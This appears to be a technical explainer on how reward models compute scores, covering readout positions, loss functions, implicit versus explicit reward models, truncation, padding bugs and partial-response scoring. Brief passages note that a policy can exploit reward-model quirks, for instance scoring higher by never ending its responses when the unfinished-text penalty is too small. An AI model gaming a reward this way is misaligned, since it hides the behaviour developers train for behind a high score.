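# Where a reward model computes its score, and what the final token reads

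## How does a reward model turn a conversation into one number?

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to grade text instead of writing it. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers usually copy an existing language model and train the copy on comparisons in which a person or another AI system has picked the better of two responses (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*). A higher score should then mean that such a judge would be more likely to pick the response. Developers mostly use the scores to train a second language model, called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more common. Quirks in the scores can therefore carry over into the policy's behaviour.

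Single-number reward models are now used alongside other graders. For tasks that a program can check, such as a maths answer or code with tests, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends using the program because it takes almost no compute, gives the same score every time, and is harder for the policy to exploit. The guide reserves learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness, which programs mostly cannot check. Generative judges, which *RRC* (2026) treats as the other mainstream type of reward model, write out a verdict in words. Single-number models also have uses outside RLHF. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) lists automated red-teaming, filtering training data, and best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

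Most of what researchers know about how reward models work internally comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and mainly from those with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It is unclear how much of this knowledge applies to the larger private models.

### From text to a final state

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before a conversation reaches the model, software joins the user's message and the assistant's reply into one sequence and inserts special tokens to mark where each turn starts and ends. The end-of-turn token closes the assistant's message and is often the last token in the sequence.

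The model converts every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that turns up in much of the research, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the vector already there. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because every step is an addition, the vector that leaves the last layer is a plain sum, which Nadaf (2026) takes as the starting point of *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models:

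h_final = h_embed + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer 32)

Here h_embed is the vector that the token started with.

The MLP works on each token's vector separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. Each layer has many attention heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a query vector, plus a key and a value vector for each position it may draw on. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, so it comes mostly from tokens whose keys match the query well.

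Most reward models are built on language models that generate text from left to right. A causal mask gives later tokens zero weight, so the state at token 50 depends only on tokens 1 to 50. If a response goes wrong in its last sentence, no state before that sentence can reflect the mistake. Only the last token's state can depend on the whole text, which is the usual reason for reading the score there, although some designs read it elsewhere. The mask guarantees only that the whole text is available at that position, and measurements are needed to find out how much of it the attention heads carry there.

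### The score itself

An ordinary language model ends in a layer that converts the final state into a prediction of the next token. To build a reward model, developers take that layer off and fit a reward head, usually a single linear map. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the default version, which applies the head to the state at the last token that is not padding (filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length). The token that the head reads is the readout position. The score is

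r = w·h + b

where h is the final-layer state at the readout position after normalisation, a step that rescales the vector to a standard size. The weight vector w is the reward direction, and b is a constant. For the Skywork model, this means multiplying 4,096 pairs of numbers and adding up the products.

The score depends only on how far h extends along w, so two responses get the same score if their final states differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The equation also lets researchers split a score into parts, which they call attribution. Before normalisation, h is a sum of outputs, so its dot product with w is a sum too. A 32-layer model yields 65 contributions: one from each attention part, one from each MLP and one from the starting vector. The split is exact only if researchers hold the normalisation's rescaling factor fixed. That factor depends on the whole vector, so removing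 one component would change the contribution of every other.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Training data for a reward model consist of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The standard way to learn from them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a gap between two scores into a probability. As Lambert sets it out, the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

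P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the loss that training reduces is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the first response scores 2.0 and the second 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model gives a 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 82% chance that the judge prefers the first. If the judge did prefer the first, the loss is 0.20. If the judge preferred the second, the loss is 1.70 and the gradient on the gap is about four and a half times as large, so the pairs that change the model most are those it ranks confidently but wrongly.

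Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the constant b cancels out. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so training never directly compares scores across prompts. A model could add 3 to the score of every response to a cooking question and subtract 3 from the score of every response to a coding question without changing its loss. A score of 2.0 is therefore good or bad only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

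*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether another loss would do better than Bradley-Terry. It trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model with each of eight losses and compared their accuracy on RewardBench, a test described below. Plain Bradley-Terry came first with 93.8%. Six of the alternatives were within 1.5 points of it, so the choice among them hardly matters. The seventh, a cross-entropy loss that raises or lowers each response's score without comparing it to the other response in the pair, reached 87.6%.

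### One score, or nineteen

The Skywork models use the plain design. Liu and colleagues took two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it, replaced each model's final layer with a randomly initialised reward head, and trained them on about 82,000 pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces successors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest averages 70.9% over seven benchmarks, about the same as the original 27-billion-parameter model's 70.5%.

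*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which computes its score as a weighted sum of 19 ratings. It starts from a trained Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, which stays frozen. A new linear layer reads the final state at the last token and predicts the ratings, each with a label such as helpfulness, correctness, truthfulness, code readability or safety. This layer is trained on ratings from eight datasets, which the developers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Another small network, the gate, produces the weights. It reads the state at the last token of the prompt, which the response can't affect because of the causal mask, and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The weights depend on the prompt because Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily for a dangerous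 request and very little for a maths problem.

Most of the 19 ratings correlate strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract from each rating a multiple of the verbosity rating, chosen so that the remaining correlation is zero on a reference dataset. The labels name what raters were asked to assess, but they shouldn't be taken at face value, because the linear layer learns whatever in the frozen state predicts the raters' answers, including length.

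ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built from. The underlying network did not change, so the whole gain came from reading the same internal states differently.

ArmoRM's internals are the harder of the two to study because it has no single reward direction. For any given prompt, the gate's weights are fixed and the score is again a dot product with one vector, but that vector changes with the prompt. Nadaf uses the average of the 19 directions instead, so those results describe an approximation to ArmoRM's score. The two models also use different scales, so raw score changes can't be used to compare them. Across four kinds of preference pair, the average score gap between the two responses ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 on a Skywork model and from 0.02 to 0.10 on ArmoRM.

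The two models are also not independent. ArmoRM's scores determined which response was labeled better in 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs (73%) in the original Skywork training set. Where both models share a preference, Skywork may have learned it from ArmoRM.

### Two tools for reading the internal state

A linear probe is a direction, or a simple linear classifier, that researchers fit to internal states to detect a property of the text. Fein and colleagues use the difference-of-means version. To find a direction for hedging, they run the reward model on many answers that open with an admission of uncertainty and on the same answers without it. They record the final-layer state at the last non-padding token, average the states in each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. The dot product of a new state with this direction measures how strongly the property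 is present. A probe that works shows that the state contains information about the property. At the final layer, whether that information affects the score depends on the angle between the probe and w. If they are at right angles, moving the state along the probe does not change the score.

A probe needs a property that someone has thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder starts without one. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features:

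h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant vector

Each d is a feature's direction and each f its strength, and for any one text nearly all the strengths are zero. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, give the usual training loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. In the early layers of the reward models they studied, 34 to 50 features were active on average. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. With an autoencoder for the final layer, each unit of a feature adds the dot product of w and the feature's direction to the score. The reconstruction is never perfect, and what it misses may also contribute to the score.

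### Three benchmarks

RewardBench is the oldest of the three tests used repeatedly in this research. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The model is correct if it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing would average 50%. Lambert and colleagues built four main sections: Chat (358 items), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). By late 2024, the leading models scored above 90%.

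*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus and ties. In the first five, the model must score one good response above three bad ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The Ties domain has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and also tests whether the score gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5% on the first RewardBench but 73.1% on RewardBench 2. Its V2 successor of the same size led the original RewardBench 2 table with 84.1%, though *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has since reported a higher score for a system that combines a rubric-based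 judge, an overall rating and program checks.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates the correctness of a response from its style. For each of 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety, it has a correct and a wrong response, each in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, grouped into three splits.

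| Correct response | Wrong response: short | Wrong response: long, plain | Wrong response: long, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Long, plain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Long, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Hard split, the wrong answer has the showier presentation. A better Hard score can come from less sensitivity to length, to formatting or to both, although people often describe the split as a test of formatting bias. In one of its three comparisons, the wrong answer is longer but has no extra formatting. In another, both answers are long and only the wrong one has Markdown, but the wrong one is still longer on average (489 tokens against 351 in chat, 720 against 500 in maths).

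Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the original ranking, averaged 70.1% overall, but its scores ranged from 89.0% on Easy to 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Accuracy on such tests is only a rough guide to how well a reward model trains a policy. In a small comparison of reward models and the policies trained with them, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench results and the policies' performance on maths, code and safety tasks (p = 0.07). Malik and colleagues found that policies can perform much worse when the reward model and the policy were trained from different base models, even when the reward model scores highly on benchmarks.

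## Does it matter which token the score is read from?

Most reward models compute the score at the last token, but researchers have also tried averages and maxima across tokens, and combinations of layers. Readouts that include the end of the text have done best each time, though often by a margin small enough to be noise. Dropping the reward head and scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens makes a larger difference.

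### What each readout can depend on

"The last token" could mean either the last content token, which is the final piece of the answer and often a full stop, or the end-of-turn token right after it. The states at both positions can depend on the whole prompt and response. The end-of-turn token has the advantage of being the same in every conversation, whereas the last content token's state also carries information about which word or punctuation mark came last. But the end-of-turn token is useful only if the network has learned to gather information there and the software that formats the conversation has included the token.

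Mean pooling averages the states of many tokens. With a linear head, averaging the states is the same as averaging scores:

w·(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n = (w·h₁ + … + w·hₙ)/n

Each term on the right is the score the head would give if the response stopped at that token, apart from the constant b. Most of the average consists of scores for unfinished answers. If a 400-token answer goes wrong only in its last 20 tokens, the mistake can affect just 5% of the terms. But mean pooling may have an advantage if the attention heads fail to carry some early detail to the end of the text, because the average still includes the states where that detail appeared.

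Max pooling keeps the largest value of each coordinate of the vector across all tokens. Under a causal mask, adding text never changes the earlier states, so each pooled coordinate either rises or stays the same as a response gets longer. The pooled vector also mixes coordinates from different tokens, so it may not resemble any state the network produced.

A readout can also combine several layers at one position. The final state is a sum that already includes what the earlier layers added, but a head that reads only this sum cannot weight each layer separately.

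### The last token against the alternatives

*Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared four readouts on LLaMA-7B, a language model without chat training. A reward model was trained with each readout on about 91,000 human comparisons of how helpful or harmless two replies were. The last content token gave the highest test accuracy throughout training, and max pooling gave the lowest. The end-of-sentence token, one position after the last content token, gave clearly worse accuracy than that token. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the exact gaps are hard to determine.

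The mask cannot explain why the end-of-sentence token did worse, since its state can depend on everything the last content token's state can. Cheng and colleagues suggest that LLaMA's pretraining had not included this token. The network would then have had to learn what to do at that position from the preference data alone, and they think fewer than 200,000 pairs were too few. They did not repeat the comparison on a model already trained with the token. If they are right, the finding should not carry over to most current reward models, which start from chat models that have already learned to end their turns with such a token.

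Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give exact figures in *You Only Judge Once*, but for a different kind of model. Their reward model scores answers to questions about images and videos as well as text, and it builds on Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It puts all the candidate responses in one sequence, with a separator token between them, and a small head reads one vector per response. They trained a version with each readout on 73,000 samples and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks.

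Scoring from the last token of each response averaged 64.8% and scoring from the mean over the response averaged 64.6%, which is too close to rank them. Combining the first and last tokens did a little worse, averaging 63.4% when the head read both states side by side, 63.3% with their sum and 62.7% with their difference. The first token's state can depend only on that token and what came before the response, so it adds almost no information about the response's quality. Even these losses are uncertain. Using the difference lowered the score on the team's own image benchmark by 6.7 points, but that benchmark has 240 prompts, so the loss amounts to 16 of them.

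This is also an imperfect guide to ordinary reward models because the responses share one sequence, so the state at the end of the third response can depend on the first two. Letting the head's input reflect the other responses may matter more than the pooling method. When Yang and colleagues scored each response separately, average accuracy on Molmo2-4B was only 54.0%. The benefit of joint scoring depends heavily on the base model, though. On Qwen3-VL-4B, separate scoring reached 63.0%, against 65.1% for joint scoring, and did better on three of the six benchmarks.

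### ProbeRM reads six layers

In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both token position and layer depth on text-only models. They first trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as ordinary reward models on 95,017 preference pairs, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then froze each network and replaced its reward head with five linear probes.

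The probes read far more than one state. ProbeRM collects states from layers 10, 15, 21, 26, 31 and 36, the last of which is the final layer. At each of these layers it takes the end-of-turn state and the mean over the answer's tokens. Joined end to end, the 12 vectors contain 30,720 numbers for the 4B model and 49,152 for the 8B model. Each probe turns them into a rating from 1 to 5:

s = 1 + 4σ(w·z + b)

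Here z is the long vector with every coordinate put on a standard scale. The five ratings cover accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to context and tone, and the response's score is their mean. The probes learned from ratings that two large language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, gave to both responses in 9,400 pairs.

The team then removed parts of the design and measured average accuracy over four benchmarks: RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench (620 pairs of correct and incorrect answers), and a set of 1,000 pairs from educational apps in which teachers picked the better response.

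| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full readout | 66.02 | 68.06 |
| End-of-turn states only | 65.31 | 67.68 |
| Answer means only | 63.95 | 65.86 |
| Last layer only | 65.18 | 67.88 |
| One probe for the average rating | 65.85 | 66.98 |
| Full readout, no preference training of the network | 64.68 | 66.00 |
| Ordinary reward model from the first stage | 61.25 | 62.46 |

Using only the end-of-turn states lowers the four-benchmark average by 0.71 points at 4B and 0.38 at 8B. Using only the last layer lowers it by 0.84 and 0.18. These gaps are tiny. If the whole 0.18 came from JudgeBench, it would amount to four or five of that benchmark's 620 pairs. If the test items are independent, sampling error alone is about 0.7 points on each average. The error on a difference is probably smaller than for two unrelated tests, since both versions score the same items, but the ablation figures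 come without error bars or repeated training runs. Both restrictions lower the average at both model sizes, which is weak evidence that the extra states help. Overfitting may also hide some of the benefit, because each probe in the full 4B version has 30,720 weights and is trained on only 18,800 responses.

Using the means alone lowers performance by 2.07 and 2.20 points. This loss is harder to attribute to chance because it is larger and nearly the same at both sizes. It also differs from the result on Molmo2-4B, where the mean did about as well as the last token. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues trained the network along with each readout, so the network could adapt to the positions the head would read. ProbeRM kept the network frozen while training the probes. If its first training stage read the score at the end of the text, as most reward models do, that stage would have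 trained the network to gather useful information there.

The ordinary reward model scored 4.8 and 5.6 points below the full version, much larger gaps than any change of position or layer produced. Even probes on a network with no preference training beat the ordinary model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the readout, because the probes learned from detailed ratings by strong models, while the ordinary head learned only which response in each pair was better. Still, the results suggest that the head's training signal matters more than exactly which states it reads.

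One result hints that different qualities are easier to read in different places. Wang and colleagues found that ProbeRM's accuracy probe relied more than the other probes on the layer-21 means, and its compliance probe relied more than the others on the layer-26 end-of-turn states. The differences were only about 3 to 4 percentage points of each probe's total contribution.

### Scoring a response without a reward head

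A language model already assigns a probability to every possible response, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses those probabilities in place of a reward head. DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs. Its score for a response is

r = β · ln(π(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt))

where π is the model in training, π_ref is usually the copy from before training, and β is a positive constant. A response gets a high score if training has made it more likely. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Researchers call this an implicit reward model, and they call a model with a reward head an explicit one.

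*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues) reported that implicit reward models generalise poorly. This was puzzling because implicit and explicit reward models can share the same network, preference pairs and Bradley-Terry loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the individual tokens in a response.

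Their argument looks at how one training step changes the score of a response that is not in the training data. To keep the mathematics simple, they hold the network's states fixed and train only the last layer. In an explicit model, that layer is the reward head, and a step on one preference pair changes the new response's score by

Δr = η · g · h_new·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

Here η is the learning rate, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The new score rises if h_new is more closely aligned with the chosen response's state than with the rejected one's. The words of the response matter only through its state, so a paraphrase with nearly the same state as the original gets nearly the same boost.

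In an implicit model, the last layer is the unembedding matrix, which turns a state into next-token predictions and has one row for each token in the vocabulary. When each response is a single token, the score gap in the loss depends only on the rows of the chosen and rejected tokens, so training moves only the rows of tokens that appear as responses in the training data. Suppose the training pairs prefer "yes" to "no", and a test pair compares "certainly" with "never". Neither test token's row has moved, so the two get identical scores and accuracy stays at 50% however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove this for any test set made up of unseen tokens. Under the same assumptions, they show that an explicit head comes to rely on the direction that separates the chosen and rejected training states by the widest margin, and eventually ranks correctly every unseen pair that this direction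 ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on how well the network's states capture meaning.

With longer responses, an implicit score can even move the wrong way. Tokens compete for probability at each position, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely. In the general formula, each token of the new response interacts with each token of the training response. The coefficient is positive if the tokens match, and likely to be negative if they differ but would fit in each other's place. Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase of it.

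### How large the gap is in practice

Razin and colleagues first tested this on four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses agreed, for example "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly. On reworded responses, such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had mostly reversed the ranking. The wording may have exaggerated the effect, because two of the four rejected training responses began with "My", and so did both of the reworded responses that should have won. That would still be a mistake caused by surface tokens, but it makes 2% a poor estimate of how implicit models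 usually do on paraphrases.

The main experiments used more natural text and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models learned from 2,000 general chat comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, and another from 1,000 comparisons of maths solutions from RewardMATH. Unlike in the theory, all the parameters could change during training.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
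|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths problems from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models generalised worse here to new wording, but not to new subjects. After training on chat, they were about 10 points better than explicit models on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Explicit models also lost almost 9 points under paraphrasing and translation. The training sets were small next to the roughly 82,000 pairs behind the original Skywork models, so the gaps could be different at that scale.

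The position of the readout does not seem to explain the difference between implicit and explicit reward models. It could have mattered because an implicit score adds up terms computed in the middle of the response, where the states cannot reflect what comes later, while an explicit head reads the end. But when Razin and colleagues trained explicit models whose heads read the states at every intermediate token, the gap remained. It also remained when they removed π_ref from the implicit score. They allow that intermediate states could hurt when the last token changes the meaning of the whole response.

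Another kind of reward model adds a question after the response, asking whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. In the same experiments, these models were also more robust to rewording than implicit ones, so using token probabilities is not a problem in itself. These models always use the probability of the same token at the same point, so the words of the response affect the score only through the network's state, much as they do with a reward head.

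*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* gives a different explanation for the weakness of implicit models. It argues that DPO has to learn to generate good answers, which is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones. Razin and colleagues tested this idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. On new puzzles, their implicit models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, even though the implicit models never generated a valid route.

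This is possible because the implicit score measures relative change. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion, that answer will outscore a wrong one whose probability has not changed, but the model will still almost never write the correct answer. So difficulty in generating answers cannot be the general reason for the gap. *Empirical Studies* also attributes the gap to large vocabularies and rare tokens, and it reports that implicit scores improve without the softmax, the step that converts raw token scores into probabilities. Both points fit well with the finding that implicit models depend too much on particular tokens.

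### Linear heads and deeper ones

Developers can also change the head without moving the readout position. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared heads with one to five layers on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, using about 200,000 preference pairs. Most of the deeper heads had an activation function, a nonlinear step between layers. The figures are overall accuracy on benchmarks that contain questions about images.

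| Reward head | VL-Reward Bench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer (linear) | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| 2 layers, no activation | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| 2 layers, Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 layers, SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 layers, SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 layers, SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| 5 layers, SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that two layers with SiLU work best and a linear head works worst, although the four-layer head did worse than the linear one on VL-Reward Bench. Their results give reasons for caution. Two layers without an activation function are equivalent to a single linear layer, because multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product. The 2.9-point gain on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench from adding the second layer must therefore come from how training happened to go, not from a more flexible head. Several of the other gaps in the table are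 about that size. Accuracy on VL-Reward Bench also falls from two layers to four and rises again at five, for no obvious reason.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on Molmo2-4B and found a smaller advantage for a two-layer SiLU head, which averaged 64.8% compared with 64.0% for a linear head. Tanh, which was second best on both benchmarks in *BaseReward*, came last with 60.5%. The two experiments modestly support using a two-layer SiLU head in multimodal reward models, but neither tested text-only models.

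A deeper head also makes a reward model harder to study, because attribution relies on a single reward direction. With a nonlinear head, the direction that raises the score fastest changes from one hidden state to the next.

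## What happens to the score when the text is cut off or padded?

Reading the score at the last token works only if the end of the response is present and the software finds it. Otherwise, the model still returns an ordinary-looking score, but it can be close to meaningless because standard training shapes the score only at the end of a response. When the score is read halfway through, most ordinary reward models pick the better of two responses about as often as random guessing would.

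### Losing the end or the beginning

A reward model can take in a limited number of tokens, and software usually shortens longer texts to fit. If the limit is 4,096 tokens and a conversation has 4,500, keeping only the first 4,096 removes the last part of the answer and the end-of-turn token. The head then reads the state at the last remaining token, often in the middle of a sentence. The score is still w·h + b, but training fitted w to states at the ends of finished responses. Unless the developers cut long training examples in the same way, the head wasn't trained on states like this one. If the prompt alone fills the limit, truncation removes the whole response, so every response to that prompt gets the same score.

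Keeping the last 4,096 tokens preserves the end-of-turn token but removes the start of the conversation, which may contain the question. If the question is removed, the reward model scores an answer such as "Yes, you can take both together" without the names of the medicines, even though that answer is correct for some pairs and dangerous for others.

In ProbeRM, the six-layer design described above, Wang and colleagues cut conversations longer than 4,096 tokens to the first 512 and the last 3,584. This keeps the end-of-turn token, but a 6,000-token conversation would lose tokens 513 to 2,416, including a question at the end of a 2,000-token prompt. If a response has no end-of-turn token, ProbeRM uses the last valid token, which brings back the problem of an unfamiliar state.

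Developers can also cut text from the prompt. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) did this in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. They dropped the last paragraph of overlong posts, which left the summary and its end token intact.

These consequences follow from the design, but there are few direct tests of truncation on current reward models. The experiments below deliberately cut responses, but none measures what happens when the question is missing.

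### Finding the last real token

When software pads a batch of conversations, it has to find where each real text ends. Huang and colleagues' code looks for the first padding token and steps back one position. If there is no padding, it takes the last token.

Suppose an answer's full stop is at position 25, its end token is at 26, and padding starts at 27. The code finds the first padding token, at 27, and reads the position before it, 26. Some developers use the same token for padding and for ending a text. The first match is then at 26, so the head reads the full stop at 25. The error can be much larger in a chat, where the same token may also close the user's message. If that token is at position 12, the head reads position 11. The causal mask prevents the state there from depending on the response, so every response to the prompt gets the same score.

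Searching backwards for the last token that isn't padding avoids the larger error but still skips the real end token. A padding mask, a list of ones for real tokens and zeros for padding, avoids both errors if the software creates it while adding the padding. Software that reconstructs the mask later by looking for padding tokens would skip the real end token again.

Reading one token early may be harmless if the training software did the same, because the head then learned to read the last content token. The risk comes from reading the score at a different position in use than in training.

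Huang and colleagues advise against using the same token for padding and the end of the text, for a different reason. Fine-tuning normally ignores padding, so it would ignore the end token too, and the policy would not learn to stop. It would then produce more unfinished responses, which reward models give low scores. Which side the padding is on seems to matter little if the software adjusts the mask. Moving it from the right to the left changed the average score of their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model by only 0.0005.

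### Scores in the middle of a response

Because of the causal mask, one pass through the model gives the score for every possible cut, with nothing added after the cut.

Huang and colleagues printed the token-by-token scores for a summary written by a 1-billion-parameter policy. The first six tokens scored between −7.04 and −4.47, the last content token, a question mark, scored 0.24, and the end token scored 0.65. Scores before the end token were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined. Their 1-billion-parameter reward models gave complete summaries scores with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so cutting this summary after any of its first six tokens would have lowered its score by at least three standard deviations.

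In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven ordinary reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 90% of the Skywork preference pairs and tested them on the rest. The models picked the better response 84% to 94% of the time at the final token, but only 48% to 60% of the time at the middle token. Only the two largest, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached 60%. The problem isn't specific to the Skywork data, since a Llama-3.1-8B model's middle-token accuracy was between 49% and 54% across nine combinations of three training and three test datasets.

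Much shorter cuts gave slightly better results in a different setting. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons of chat responses, and cut both responses in each pair to the same length. Reward models scored the preferred response higher in 57% of pairs when the responses were cut to 5 tokens, and in 60% when they were cut to 50.

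The better response can have the worse opening, so a low figure here is not always a mistake by the reward model. Judging the text so far is a different task from predicting how it will turn out. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the partial responses, and the reward models agreed with them more than 65% of the time at every length.

### Do partial scores predict final ones?

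Several methods save computation by scoring responses before they are complete and dropping the weak ones. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) start with a very large pool of responses and discard the lowest-scoring fraction whenever GPU memory is about to run out. To test the idea, they drew 1,000 responses to one prompt and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. The response with the best final score had a partial score of 2.92. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without losing the best response.

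That threshold is known only in hindsight. The prompt, a question about how to hack into a bank account, was also an easy case because the first sentence often shows whether the response is a refusal. Sun and colleagues also plotted correlations for 100 more prompts and describe the relationship as positive, but they don't give an average coefficient.

Later work gives numbers, but they are hard to compare:

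| Source | Reward model | Sample | Correlation with the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InCo-DPO* (2025) | ArmoRM | Five responses per UltraFeedback prompt, first 100 tokens | 0.81 |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) | DeBERTa-v3-large | 50 HH-RLHF prompts, three successive blocks of tokens | 0.51 after the first block, 0.97 after the third |

Both sets of figures probably overstate how well an ordinary last-token model can compare unfinished responses. In *InCo-DPO*, responses shorter than 100 tokens count as both partial and final, so their two scores are identical. The correlation also seems to pool different prompts, and differences between prompts alone could raise it because training never fixes the scale across prompts. DeBERTa has no causal mask, so its internal states differ from those of the models discussed here. A correlation of 0.97 is also less impressive if the third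 block contains most of the response.

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that scores after 32 to 64 tokens reliably predict final scores on maths problems. It used a process reward model, which is trained to grade the individual steps of a solution, so the result is weak evidence about models trained only on complete responses.

*TreeBoN* (2024) used ordinary reward models this way and found no clear advantage for an earlier version of speculative rejection over plain best-of-N with about the same amount of compute. GPT-4 preferred speculative rejection 49.7% of the time for responses of up to 192 tokens and 48.8% for up to 384, with an uncertainty of about 2.9 points. These tests used only 16 to 19 responses per prompt, whereas Sun and colleagues could start with thousands. A noisy partial score may be good enough to remove the worst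 responses from a large pool but not to choose among a few good ones.

The end-of-turn token may also help explain why these correlations look so much better than Nikulkov's midpoint results. Software that formats a cut response as a chat message normally adds this token after the cut, so the head reads a familiar position at the end of what looks like a short, abrupt answer. Nikulkov's midpoints don't have this token. Scoring the same cut responses with and without it would test this explanation.

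### Penalties for responses that never end

Unfinished responses are common in reinforcement learning because developers cap response length to use hardware efficiently. Lambert recommends using the reward model only when a response reaches its end token and giving unfinished responses a fixed penalty.

The penalty for unfinished text has to suit the reward model's scale. Huang and colleagues give unfinished summaries a score of −1, after shifting the reward model so that human-written reference summaries average 0. That penalty may be too small, because in one of their examples the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave the reference summary −1.66 and a fine-tuned model's summary −3.42. A policy would have scored higher by never stopping than by writing either one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a much larger penalty, such as −10. On ArmoRM's much smaller scale, even −1 would be a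 very large penalty.

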